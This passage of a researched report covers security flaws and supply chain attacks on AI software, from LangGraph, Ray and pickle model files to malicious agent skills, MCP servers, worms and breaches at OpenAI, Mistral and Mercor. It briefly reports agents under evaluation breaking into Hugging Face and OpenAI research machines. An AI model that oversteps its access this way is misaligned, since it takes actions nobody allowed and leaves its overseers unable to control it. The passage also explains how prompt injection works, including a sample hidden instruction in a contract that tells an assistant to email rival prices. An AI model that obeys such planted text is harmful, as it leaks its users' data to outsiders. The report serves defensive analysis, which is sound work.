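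- LangGraph's add-on for saving an agent's progress in SQLite, a small database, allowed database injection (CVE-2025-67644).

The second was the most severe, with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. The third affects only systems that use the SQLite add-on, so the article was too sweeping when it called the three flaws independent ways to drain data from "any enterprise LangChain deployment".

In June, the security company Check Point showed that the LangGraph flaw was worse than it had looked, because LangGraph also rebuilt saved objects in an unsafe way (CVE-2026-28277). An attacker could combine the two flaws to go from changing a database query to controlling the server, according to The Hacker News' *LangGraph Flaw Chain Exposes Self-Hosted AI Agents to Remote Code Execution* (2026). Individually, the flaws scored only 7.3 and 6.8 for severity, so a company that repairs only "critical" flaws,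 usually those scoring 9 or more, would have left both in place.

LangChain's developers had fixed the flaws by the time Check Point published the details. Callahan adds that LangChain's own hosted service was not vulnerable. Companies were at risk if they ran LangGraph themselves and stored its progress in SQLite or in Redis, another database.

VentureBeat's article says these frameworks and Langflow have "the same holes". The flaws are similar in kind, but decoy servers and CISA's entries document repeated attacks on Langflow, whereas the reports on LangChain and LangGraph describe flaws that researchers found. One reason may be that Langflow is a complete application that accepts network connections. LangChain is a library inside other programs, so an attacker first has to find a program that passes outside input to the flawed part. VentureBeat also points out that common security tools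 often miss attacks on such libraries, because the damage happens deep inside imported code. Successful attacks may therefore be underreported.

### Ray clusters open to the internet

Companies use Ray to train and serve models. Ray runs whatever code it receives, and before version 2.52 it had no token authentication, so anyone who could reach an ordinary cluster over the network could run code on it.

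Whether this counts as a flaw has been in dispute since 2023. It is listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8, but SecurityWeek reports that Anyscale, the company behind Ray, objected that the documentation clearly tells users to keep clusters inside a controlled network. Because of the dispute, most automated scanners did not warn about it, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, which described the first large wave of attacks in March 2024. Oligo counted thousands of compromised servers, while SecurityWeek reports hundreds of clusters. These may be different counts of the same attack, since one cluster contains many machines.

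Despite the warnings in the documentation, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet by November 2025, compared with the few thousand that Oligo Security had seen during the first campaign. New groups of attackers were exploiting them and using hijacked clusters to find and infect others.

The 230,000 figure is a count of exposed servers, not of the companies that own them, and nobody has shown that attackers broke into most of these servers. Even so, such large growth makes Anyscale's position look weak in practice. The company was right that Ray is unsafe on an open network, but many users either never read that advice or ignored it. Ray's developers have now added authentication, so they seem to have accepted part of the criticism.

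An intruder can do much more on a Ray cluster than on a typical Langflow server, because nothing in Ray separates the intruder's code from the owner's jobs. If the owner of an open cluster was training a model on it, the intruder could probably have copied the weights along with the credentials.

### Copied code in serving engines

Large models often need several processors or machines, so the parts of a serving engine constantly exchange messages. Several engines did this with ZeroMQ, a common messaging library, and pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickled data can carry instructions that run when the object is rebuilt. The engines rebuilt each incoming message without checking who had sent it, so anyone who could reach the right network port could run code on a machine serving the model.

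Researchers at Oligo first found this flaw in Meta's framework for its Llama models, and Meta fixed it in October 2024. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the researchers had then found nearly identical code in other engines. Developers had copied code, including the flaw, from one project to another. The table shows how each project responded, according to Oligo Security.

| Project | Response |
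|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | May 2025: made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025: added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Still vulnerable when Oligo published |
| SGLang | Acknowledged the problem but had not patched it when Oligo published |

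The missing fix in Sarathi-Serve probably matters less than the one in SGLang, because Sarathi-Serve is a research project. Changing the data format does not guarantee safety. LangGraph's unsafe loading flaw involved msgpack, the format Modular chose as the safer option. The risk depends on whether the program reading the data will rebuild arbitrary objects from it.

The severity ratings offered little guidance on how urgently companies should fix these flaws. The original flaw in Meta's software has two official scores, 6.3 and 9.3.

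Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet. Many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, so this does not mean that thousands of serving engines were open. In a well-run company, these ports are reachable only from an internal network, so an attacker must first get into that network to use the flaw. The flaw then gives them access to a machine that has the model weights in memory.

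### Why loading a model file can run code

Researchers share trained models as files, often through Hugging Face. Many are pickle files, because PyTorch, the most common library for training models, has traditionally saved them that way. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) explains that an attacker can insert code into a pickle file, and it lists several other saving methods with the same weakness. The inserted code runs on the developer's machine as soon as the model loads.

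Hugging Face introduced a safer format, SafeTensors, in 2022. A SafeTensors file contains only a short header and the model's numbers, so loading it cannot run code. PyTorch added a "weights-only" mode, which restricts the kinds of objects an old-style file can create when loaded.

Adoption has been slow. Until March 2025, *PickleBall* (2025) tracked models in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. It found that pickle files were still common and that their monthly downloads were increasing. Developers who convert a model to SafeTensors often keep the old file as well, so that older programs can still load it. Compatibility has also held back the weights-only mode, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026).

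Loading a model can run malicious code even if its weights are stored in a safe format, because some models come with their own Python code, which describes an unusual design and runs during loading. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using models, requires explicit permission before it runs such code, but a user who wants to try the model has little choice except to agree. Scanners can catch some malicious files, although the same study cites work by the security company JFrog on malicious code that avoids detection, for example by waiting before it acts.

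An AI lab can save its own models in a safe format, so the danger comes mainly from outside models. A researcher who downloads a small public model for comparison and loads it on a shared cluster may be running a stranger's code close to the lab's own weights.

### What studies have counted

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* gives the broadest count, covering 529 flaws in 77 projects used to build and run language models. A manual review of each flaw found 233 that an attacker could exploit remotely, and these affected only 21 of the projects. The paper also found that two flaws in RagFlow, a tool that lets models search documents, together affected 1,165 services open to the internet.

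The 2025 study also estimated what an attacker could reach in the exposed cases: model files in 35.5%, computing power in 21.1% and sensitive data in 18.1%. The researchers assigned each flaw its most likely consequence and did not break into the services to check. The model files may also be public ones that anybody can download, so the 35.5% figure is a better measure of how often this software is found alongside a model than of how many valuable models are at risk.

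*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classified 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, by the affected part of the system and the attack technique. That is nearly as many as the earlier study found in 77 projects. Some flaws recurred because of OpenClaw's design. For example, it decided which commands an agent could run partly by examining the text of the command, and attackers could word a forbidden command so that it passed. The paper traced the most complex attacks to the fact that OpenClaw spread trust decisions over many components, so no single component enforced them.

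*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) has a smaller collection, with 116 flaws from applications built on language models and from the software around them. The collection is mainly for testing how well AI tools can repair such flaws.

These totals are a poor measure of how secure a project is, because they rise when more people search for flaws and when developers report them openly. IBM published records for 29 further Langflow flaws in one day in October 2026, which probably reflects a thorough review more than a sudden decline in quality. None of the three studies compares AI software with ordinary business software of the same age and size, so the counts show that serious flaws are plentiful in AI software but not that it is worse than other software.

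### Insecure defaults, and software built to run code

One of the two main explanations for this record is that the projects are young, grew very quickly and put convenience first. Reiter and colleagues take this view, and Langflow's automatic login supports it. With this setting on, Langflow logs in every visitor as an administrator without asking for a password. Langflow's developers warned in the code that the setting was only for development, but they left it on by default until version 1.13 in October 2026. One of the flaws IBM announced that month came from an earlier, incomplete fix to this feature.

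The copied pickle code, the path traversal flaws and the database injection flaws also fit this explanation. Programmers have known how to avoid all of these for many years. If the projects' youth is the main problem, their security should improve as they mature, as it has in other kinds of software.

The second explanation is that this software exists to run code, so it can never be very safe. The researchers who described Langflow's 2025 flaw said that Langflow lets all regular users run code on the server by design, a point Paganini (2025) repeats in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. Ray also runs whatever code it receives. Callahan calls the problem architectural and cites PraisonAI, an agent framework that ran model-written code without checking or isolating it. Anyone who can influence what such a model reads may also be able to influence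 the code it writes.

The first explanation better accounts for the number of flaws. Very few of those described here were unavoidable, and developers fixed most of them without removing anything users needed. Langflow, for example, still lets users run code but now requires them to log in first. The second explanation is more useful for understanding the damage. A missing login check might expose some customer records in an ordinary web application, but in Langflow or Ray it gives a stranger control of the machine and every credential on it.

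Better defaults should reduce the number of successful attacks, but a single remaining mistake will still do serious damage. A company that runs this software has good reason to keep it off the open internet and limit the credentials it holds, even when every known flaw has a fix.

### Who is known to have suffered attacks

The documented victims are organisations that left this software open to the internet. The evidence is strongest for Ray, where Oligo found real clusters under attackers' control. Most of the detail on Langflow comes from decoy servers, including VulnCheck's count of more than 15,000 successful attempts against its own decoys. CISA's entries indicate real exploitation but do not identify the victims or give their number.

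CrowdSec describes how a typical Langflow server becomes exposed. Developers, not a security team, set it up as an internal prototype, and it later gets a public internet address. By then the server may hold model keys and database passwords, and nobody is responsible for updating it.

The problem extends beyond agent frameworks. In September 2026, CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, the workflow tool Kestra and Starlette, a component of many Python web services, to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The LiteLLM problem was separate from the year's two poisoned releases, so a company that avoided both releases could still have been running a gateway that attackers knew how to break into.

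None of these reports identifies an AI lab as a victim. Labs have security teams and strong reasons to keep training clusters and serving engines off the internet, so attackers are unlikely to breach them through the mass scanning that finds forgotten Langflow servers. But an attacker who got inside a lab's network, for example through a poisoned package on an employee's laptop, might then be able to exploit the flaws in Ray and the serving engines.

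## Plugins and agents that act with their own credentials

An ordinary program uses a credential only in the ways its programmers coded. A billing system with a database password runs the same few queries every night, and anyone who reads the code can see which. An agent with the same password decides what to query as it works, and its decisions depend on everything it has read, including text from strangers. A company that gives an agent a credential therefore has to plan for everything the credential allows, not just what the developers intended.

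### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. For example, a supplier could add a line of white text on a white background to its contract, telling any AI that reads the file to look up rival suppliers' prices and email them to the supplier. An employee then asks the company's assistant which contracts expire this quarter. The model receives the question and the contract as one stream of words, with no reliable marker of which parts to obey. If the assistant can send email, it might follow the supplier's instructions.

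Programmers can prevent database injection by sending the command and the user's input separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

Prompt injection can also let an outsider exploit a framework's flaws. The model turns what it reads into inputs for tools, and the framework processes those inputs, so outside text often reaches the flawed part of a library. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this in May with Semantic Kernel, one of the predecessors of its Agent Framework. A single prompt made the computer running the agent open its calculator, which was harmless but proved that an attacker could have run a harmful program.

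In June, Microsoft (2026) described a related flaw in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents. Programs often trust requests from their own machine, on the assumption that only its owner can send them. An agent that browses the web undermines this assumption, because a stranger's page can trigger requests from inside the machine. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached any release on PyPI.

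Such an attack is more worrying in a release pipeline because pipelines hold secrets. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent inside a pipeline, could expose those secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub. Anyone can post a comment or bug report on most public projects, so an attacker might not have needed a stolen credential to start. Researchers found all three flaws, so the flaws are better evidence that such attacks are possible than that any have happened.

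### Tool servers and skills as a second supply chain

Agents also have their own kinds of add-on, including tool servers and skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular task, often with small scripts. Developers find tool servers and skills in public registries, much as they find packages.

A user typically installs a local tool server by adding it to the agent application's settings, and the application starts it as an ordinary program. For a remote server, the user supplies only an address, and the server's owner can change the code behind it at any time. Installing a skill means copying its folder onto the machine. Like local tool servers, skill scripts can normally read any file the user can. A malicious skill may not need a script, because its written instructions go directly to the model and act as a prompt injection.

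#### Malicious skills

Registries often do little to review the skills they list. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries that list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. An automated filter picked out 4,287 suspicious skills, which the researchers ran in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. They then reviewed 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was presented as a calculator but gave an attacker control of the user's machine. A single attacker, who imitated well-known brands, made more than half of the 157. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

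That is about one skill in 630. *MalSkills* (2026) found a somewhat higher rate, with 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 in seven registries. Of the 400, 262 came from three registries that had security checks. Both studies used automated filters to decide which skills to examine closely, so they probably missed some malicious ones.

The rate was far higher on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that one campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20% of the registry. That implies the registry held only about 4,000 skills, few enough for one campaign to flood it. An average over all registries is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in any one of them.

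*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they came from a few large campaigns and were mostly familiar supply chain abuse in a new format. In a less familiar attack, one skill attached itself to the agent's start-up, so every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code even if the user never used the skill again. Removing such a skill from the registry does not protect users who have already installed it.

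#### Tool servers that change after installation

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353. The scanner reported serious weaknesses in 11.1% of the scanned servers, but Kraishan checked a sample by hand, found many false alarms, and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of the remaining cases were servers that accepted network connections without authentication. These findings are signs of weakness in the code and not evidence of malice.

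Changes over time may be a bigger problem. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed "silently", meaning the name stayed the same while the description or destination changed. In 370 cases, the server's remote address moved to a different host, and MCP does not notify existing users of such a move. Most of these changes were probably innocent, since rewording a description counts and companies often switch hosting providers. But a company that reviewed a server at installation cannot assume the review still applies. The registry also keeps no record of what each server's tools do, so a reviewer cannot use it to see how they have changed.

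Popularity is a poor substitute for a review. Servers with more stars on GitHub were only slightly less likely to have a serious weakness.

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live internet servers in July 2026. Of 414 servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to a service. Some may have had another form of login or offered only public data, so the share open to abuse was probably lower. Padilla also found 68 flaws worth reporting and 687 tools with no access controls that could run system commands.

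### Packages that coding agents choose

Coding agents install ordinary packages too, and sometimes a model names one that does not exist. An attacker can publish a package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in Churilov's test did about as well as the commercial models, but the lowest rate has barely changed in two years.

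All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers seem slow to exploit this. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and defenders sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

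Churilov tested single replies from models that could not look anything up. An agent that checks the registry would catch an invented package name unless an attacker had already registered it.

Invented version numbers are less dangerous than invented package names. Sonatype's *Trust At Machine Scale* reports that 27.76% of 36,870 AI upgrade recommendations named versions that did not exist. Only someone with the right to publish a package can add a version to it, so following this advice usually causes an error rather than installing malware.

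#### Outdated versions

Models are trained on old code and tend to choose old package versions, which may have known flaws. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks, each repeated three times. Among the runs that used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both chose an outdated version in every GitHub Actions run, where they relied on version numbers from their training data, but in none of the Python or npm runs, where they mostly used installation commands that fetch the latest release.

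*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that ten models tended to choose the same vulnerable dependency versions, so switching models would not help much. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem either, but outside tools could.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar et al., 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in real projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. A safe version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents may have been given different kinds of tasks, so the comparison does not prove that their judgement is worse. Still, the agents' changes introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while humans' changes fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

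YUL, Sharma and colleagues' tool, checks each dependency before the agent can write it into a project and blocks outdated or invented ones. With YUL, Claude ended up with the latest version in 93% of its outdated runs, and DeepSeek did in 96%. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's messages as a possible prompt injection, partly because they named versions newer than its training data. In two runs, the check failed as a result. Claude did not treat the messages this way, because its software instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user.

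A serious drawback of YUL's rule is that the latest version may be poisoned. During the hours when LiteLLM's October release was online, the rule would have steered agents towards it. A safer check would add a minimum release age, with an exception for urgent fixes.

### AI tools in the worm campaigns

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. Some worms do this by using stolen publishing credentials to infect more packages. In 2025 and 2026, attacks with these worms increasingly used developers' AI tools.

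In August 2025, attackers published a poisoned release of Nx, a popular tool for building software, which stayed online for just over five hours. According to StepSecurity, the malware looked for AI command-line tools on the victim's machine and used them to search for secrets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to an older tactic in which attackers use trusted programs that are already installed. An AI tool suits this tactic well because it can often read the developer's files and needs only a description of what to find.

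In February 2026, attackers went further and added hostile tool servers to coding assistants, according to AI Era's *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm*. The servers used prompt injection to make the assistants read the user's keys. AI Era is a minor source, so these details are less certain than those of the Nx attack.

Some coding tools run commands from a project's settings files, so opening a contaminated project could be enough to start an infection. The Miasma worm exploited this. On 5 June, 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories went offline within 105 seconds after a developer opened a contaminated folder, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. NSFOCUS describes Miasma as a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that first spread through npm in September 2025.

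Less than a month after npm stopped running install scripts by default, a new Shai-Hulud campaign was running its code through the settings of editors and AI agents (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026, *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier*). Yassin and Rapoport present this as evidence that npm's change was not enough. Miasma had already used a similar route in June, so npm's change probably did not cause the shift to editor and agent settings, though it gave attackers another reason to make it.

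The worms also kept spreading through packages. In August, Microsoft found a Shai-Hulud variant in more than 400 npm packages from unrelated publishers. By September, the worm was searching 469 locations for credentials, including AI tool settings, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

### An agent with a person's full token

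The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it use its owner's login, which lets it do everything the owner can. An engineer who is allowed to delete a database or publish a release may do so only twice a year, and would be suspicious if a stranger asked for it in a bug report. An agent has the same permissions at every step and may follow the stranger's instructions. The owner's token in LiteLLM's agent platform was an extreme case.

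Borrowed tokens also make an incident harder to investigate. If a tool server passes a user's token to another service, that service's logs record the server's actions as the user's. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many tool servers ask for more access than they need. Kraishan's scanner looked for such servers, but 32 of the 42 alarms Kraishan checked were false.

An agent can misuse its access or break into systems without an attacker's help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, and some reached OpenAI's own research computers (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

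### What the remedies cost

A separate service account gives the agent its own identity and only the access its job requires. The company can then tell from the logs which actions the agent took, and can revoke the agent's access without locking out an employee. However, the agent can no longer open everything its user can. The contracts assistant could not open an employee's private folder unless someone granted it access. If the whole company shared one assistant account, the assistant might also show contracts meant only for the legal team to junior staff, so it would still have to check who was asking.

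Narrow, short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with them. A token that can only propose changes to one repository and expires after an hour is of little use to a thief the next day. But developers have to work out which permissions each task needs, and they are tempted to grant too many because an agent that lacks one stops halfway. Expiry also does little against hostile code that can request new tokens, as the malware in Microsoft's package tried to do.

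A sandbox confines the agent to a closed-off environment containing only the files it needs. Some designs also save copies of the files so the user can undo a destructive action. This does not reverse data theft, so a sandbox that holds secrets also needs limits on outgoing data. These limits hinder a coding agent, which may need the internet to install packages, read current documentation or reach a remote tool server. Sandboxes can also fail. Sharma and colleagues cite research that measures how often leading models escape from the containers that commonly hold coding agents.

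The main drawback of human approval is the attention it requires. Someone who has to approve two hundred commands a day will soon stop reading them. Asking only about risky actions helps, but software then has to identify those actions, and OpenClaw's checks did not do so reliably. The approval also has to come from an account that the agent cannot use. Otherwise an intruder can give the approval, as one did at LiteLLM in October.

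Automatic checks before each action require fewer resources. Sharma and colleagues describe a check by Bagmar and Saraf that inspects package installation commands and caught 10 of 11 simulated attacks. Such checks work well for narrow, predictable dangers but cannot cover everything an agent might do.

For most deployers, a separate account with narrow permissions is probably the best place to start. It takes some work to set up, but it limits the damage when a prompt injection succeeds and nobody is watching.

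## What supply chain attacks have taken from AI companies

In the spring of 2026, compromised software packages reached at least three companies in the AI industry. OpenAI had two such incidents within six weeks. The French AI lab Mistral found malicious code in packages published under its name. Mercor, which supplies training data to several labs, had a large data breach after the March attack on LiteLLM.

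The attackers took credentials, personal data and probably some source code. No company has reported losing model weights. Most of what is known comes from the companies or the attackers, and their accounts often conflict.

### OpenAI and Axios

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. It gets more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. In late March, attackers took over the npm account of a lead maintainer and published two malicious releases that gave them remote control of any Windows, Mac or Linux machine that ran either one. The releases stayed online for a few hours.

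OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that one of the company's release pipelines downloaded and ran a poisoned release on 31 March. The pipeline signed OpenAI's Mac apps, including the ChatGPT desktop app and the coding tool Codex, so it had access to a signing certificate, which Macs use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. It also held the material for notarisation, a check by Apple that an app must pass before Macs will open it by default.

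OpenAI concluded that the attackers had "likely" not obtained the certificate, mainly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job. It published no logs that would let outsiders check this. It still treated the certificate as stolen, which was sensible because a fake ChatGPT app signed with it would look genuine to many users.

OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Neither OpenAI nor SecurityWeek mentions any claim by the attackers to have OpenAI's data.

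Replacing the certificate took weeks. OpenAI immediately blocked new notarisations that used the old one, but waited until 8 May to revoke it, because revocation could stop Macs from opening new downloads of older versions of its apps. Everyone using the apps on a Mac had to update by then.

OpenAI blamed the pipeline's use of a floating version tag, instead of one exact version pinned by its hash, and its lack of a minimum release age. A one-day minimum would have blocked the poisoned releases, which were online for only a few hours. Both settings are easy to fix, so it is striking that a leading lab had fixed neither in a pipeline that handled such a sensitive key.

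### OpenAI and TanStack

TanStack is a collection of JavaScript packages for building user interfaces. On 11 May, TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in TanStack's publishing process and released 84 malicious files across 42 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The wider campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, hit more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI that day. The attackers published through the projects' own release systems, so the malicious versions looked legitimate.

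The malware infected the devices of two OpenAI employees and from there reached some of the internal source code repositories they could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the attackers took "only limited credential material" from these repositories and no other information or code.

The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. SecurityWeek calls these certificates stolen, but OpenAI does not say whether they were among the credentials taken. The company replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. It again reported no evidence of access to user data, production systems or intellectual property. As with Axios, neither account mentions the attackers claiming to have OpenAI's data.

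OpenAI had retired the certificate from the Axios incident three days before the TanStack attack, and Mac users then had to update again by 12 June.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI had started to introduce, in stages, a minimum release age for packages, stronger protection for the keys in its pipelines, and software that checks where new packages come from. The two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

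The slow rollout is a plausible explanation, but another problem was that malware on an ordinary employee's device could reach repositories containing signing certificates for four operating systems. A minimum release age would have blocked this package. Storing the certificates where employees' devices cannot read them would also help against malware that arrives another way, such as through an email attachment.

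### Mistral

During the same campaign, a worm published malicious versions of Mistral's software development kits (SDKs), the packages customers use to connect their programs to its models. Mistral (2026) lists nine versions on npm and one on PyPI, available for roughly three hours on each registry during the night of 11 to 12 May.

The npm versions were harmless because they relied on a file that did not exist. But the PyPI version collected credentials from Linux machines when a program loaded it, so Mistral's customers were at risk as well as Mistral.

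Mistral traced the incident to one developer's device and reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". It closed the investigation on 14 May, two days after first publishing its advisory. The advisory does not mention source code theft.

An account using TeamPCP's name soon claimed a much larger haul, offering about 450 internal Mistral repositories, roughly five gigabytes in total, for $25,000 in a forum post. The seller promised the files to a single buyer and threatened to publish them all if nobody bought them within a week. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the seller said the files included code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The post listed plausible-looking repository names but contained no samples or technical proof.

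Mistral then disclosed more than it had in the advisory. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the company told BleepingComputer, a security news site, that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe.

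The advisory and the later statement can both be true if Mistral does not count the codebase system as "global infrastructure". But customers who read only the advisory would not have guessed that attackers had been in a system that manages the company's code.

TeamPCP most likely copied some real repositories of secondary importance. In its statement, Mistral mentions affected data and does not deny a theft. The figure of 450 repositories is unproven, as is the claim that they reveal how Mistral trains its models. The low price also suggests that the files were not especially valuable, although the group may have wanted money quickly.

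The size of the files makes it very unlikely that they included the weights of a large model. A model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. That is nearly three times the size of everything TeamPCP was offering.

### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to help train AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), and Meta was also a customer when Mercor was breached. The attackers got in through the LiteLLM releases that TeamPCP poisoned in March. At the start of April, Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

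A different group, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data. Lapsus$ is an older extortion gang best known for tricking people into giving up their logins. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) cites researchers at the security company Wiz, who said that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. TeamPCP may therefore have collected the credentials and left the theft and extortion to Lapsus$.

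#### How much data Lapsus$ took

Smalley reported that Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while Nolan reported a day or so later that the group claimed up to four terabytes. The group published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the stolen data reportedly also contained source code, contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans, interview recordings and facial biometrics.

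These categories are plausible because Mercor collects such material in its normal business. TechInformed reports that the company's privacy policy covers CVs, interview recordings, transcripts and account credentials.

The claimed four terabytes is also less remarkable than it sounds, because interview recordings alone could make up most of it. Nolan equates one terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so four terabytes would hold about 4,000 hours. One lawsuit over the breach covers more than 40,000 people, which works out at about six minutes of video each.

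Nobody has publicly confirmed the figure. Australian police later estimated that TeamPCP's entire campaign had led to the theft of at least 300 gigabytes, less than a tenth of what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor alone. The police may not have counted thefts by TeamPCP's partners, or Lapsus$ may have exaggerated.

In April, Mercor declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data. In June, it said that the breach had affected only a very limited subset of sensitive information and that it had no evidence of fraud (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). This is consistent with a theft of several terabytes, because Mercor may not consider most of the files sensitive.

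OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April. The plaintiffs objected to the breach and to how Mercor had monitored them and shared their data.

#### How the labs responded

The labs worried about their own secrets. The questions, answers and grading instructions that Mercor's experts write could show a competitor what a lab is trying to teach its models. Nolan cites unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

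Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor after a data breach, WIRED reported in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data but did not stop its projects. Anthropic did not respond to WIRED, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says that Anthropic also investigated.

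By July, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, was claiming that every frontier lab had expanded its work with the company since the breach. He also told Lazarus that all of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest US technology companies, were customers except Tesla. That would include Meta, but the headline of Dina's article the next day said Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Meta may have returned by then, or Foody may have been using the word "customer" loosely. Mercor was seeking investment at a valuation of $20 billion, so he had good reason to play down the damage.

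Mercor's annualised revenue reportedly doubled to $2 billion in the four months to June, so the breach did not drive away most of its business. Lazarus suggests that the labs may have had no other source for this much expert work. If so, a supplier has less commercial reason to invest in security than the breach might suggest.

Mercor held the labs' data on its own systems, so the attackers did not need to access a lab's machines. The labs therefore could not have prevented this breach by improving their own pipelines.

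### Other companies that develop AI

In August, CloudSEK published a list of organisations whose release pipelines were potentially exposed in the March campaign. The list includes Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and X Corp, the social network company that the AI lab xAI bought in 2025. It shows 153 exposed secrets for Nvidia and 3,459 for X Corp.

CloudSEK warns that a match does not prove that an attacker got in or used a credential. For example, it lists Volkswagen with 2,242 pipeline runs but no secrets. The X Corp entry gives Twitter's old web address, so it probably concerns the social network and is poor evidence about xAI's training systems.

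CloudSEK's data cover LiteLLM and two security scanners that TeamPCP also compromised, Trivy and Checkmarx's KICS. This helps explain why the firm's count of exposed pipelines is so much higher than the number of poisoned LiteLLM downloads.

Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent, at the end of March. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes this to a packaging error. No attacker or outside package caused the leak. OpenAI says it lost no code in either of its incidents, and Mistral has not said how much it lost, so Anthropic's mistake may have exposed more code than the attacks did.

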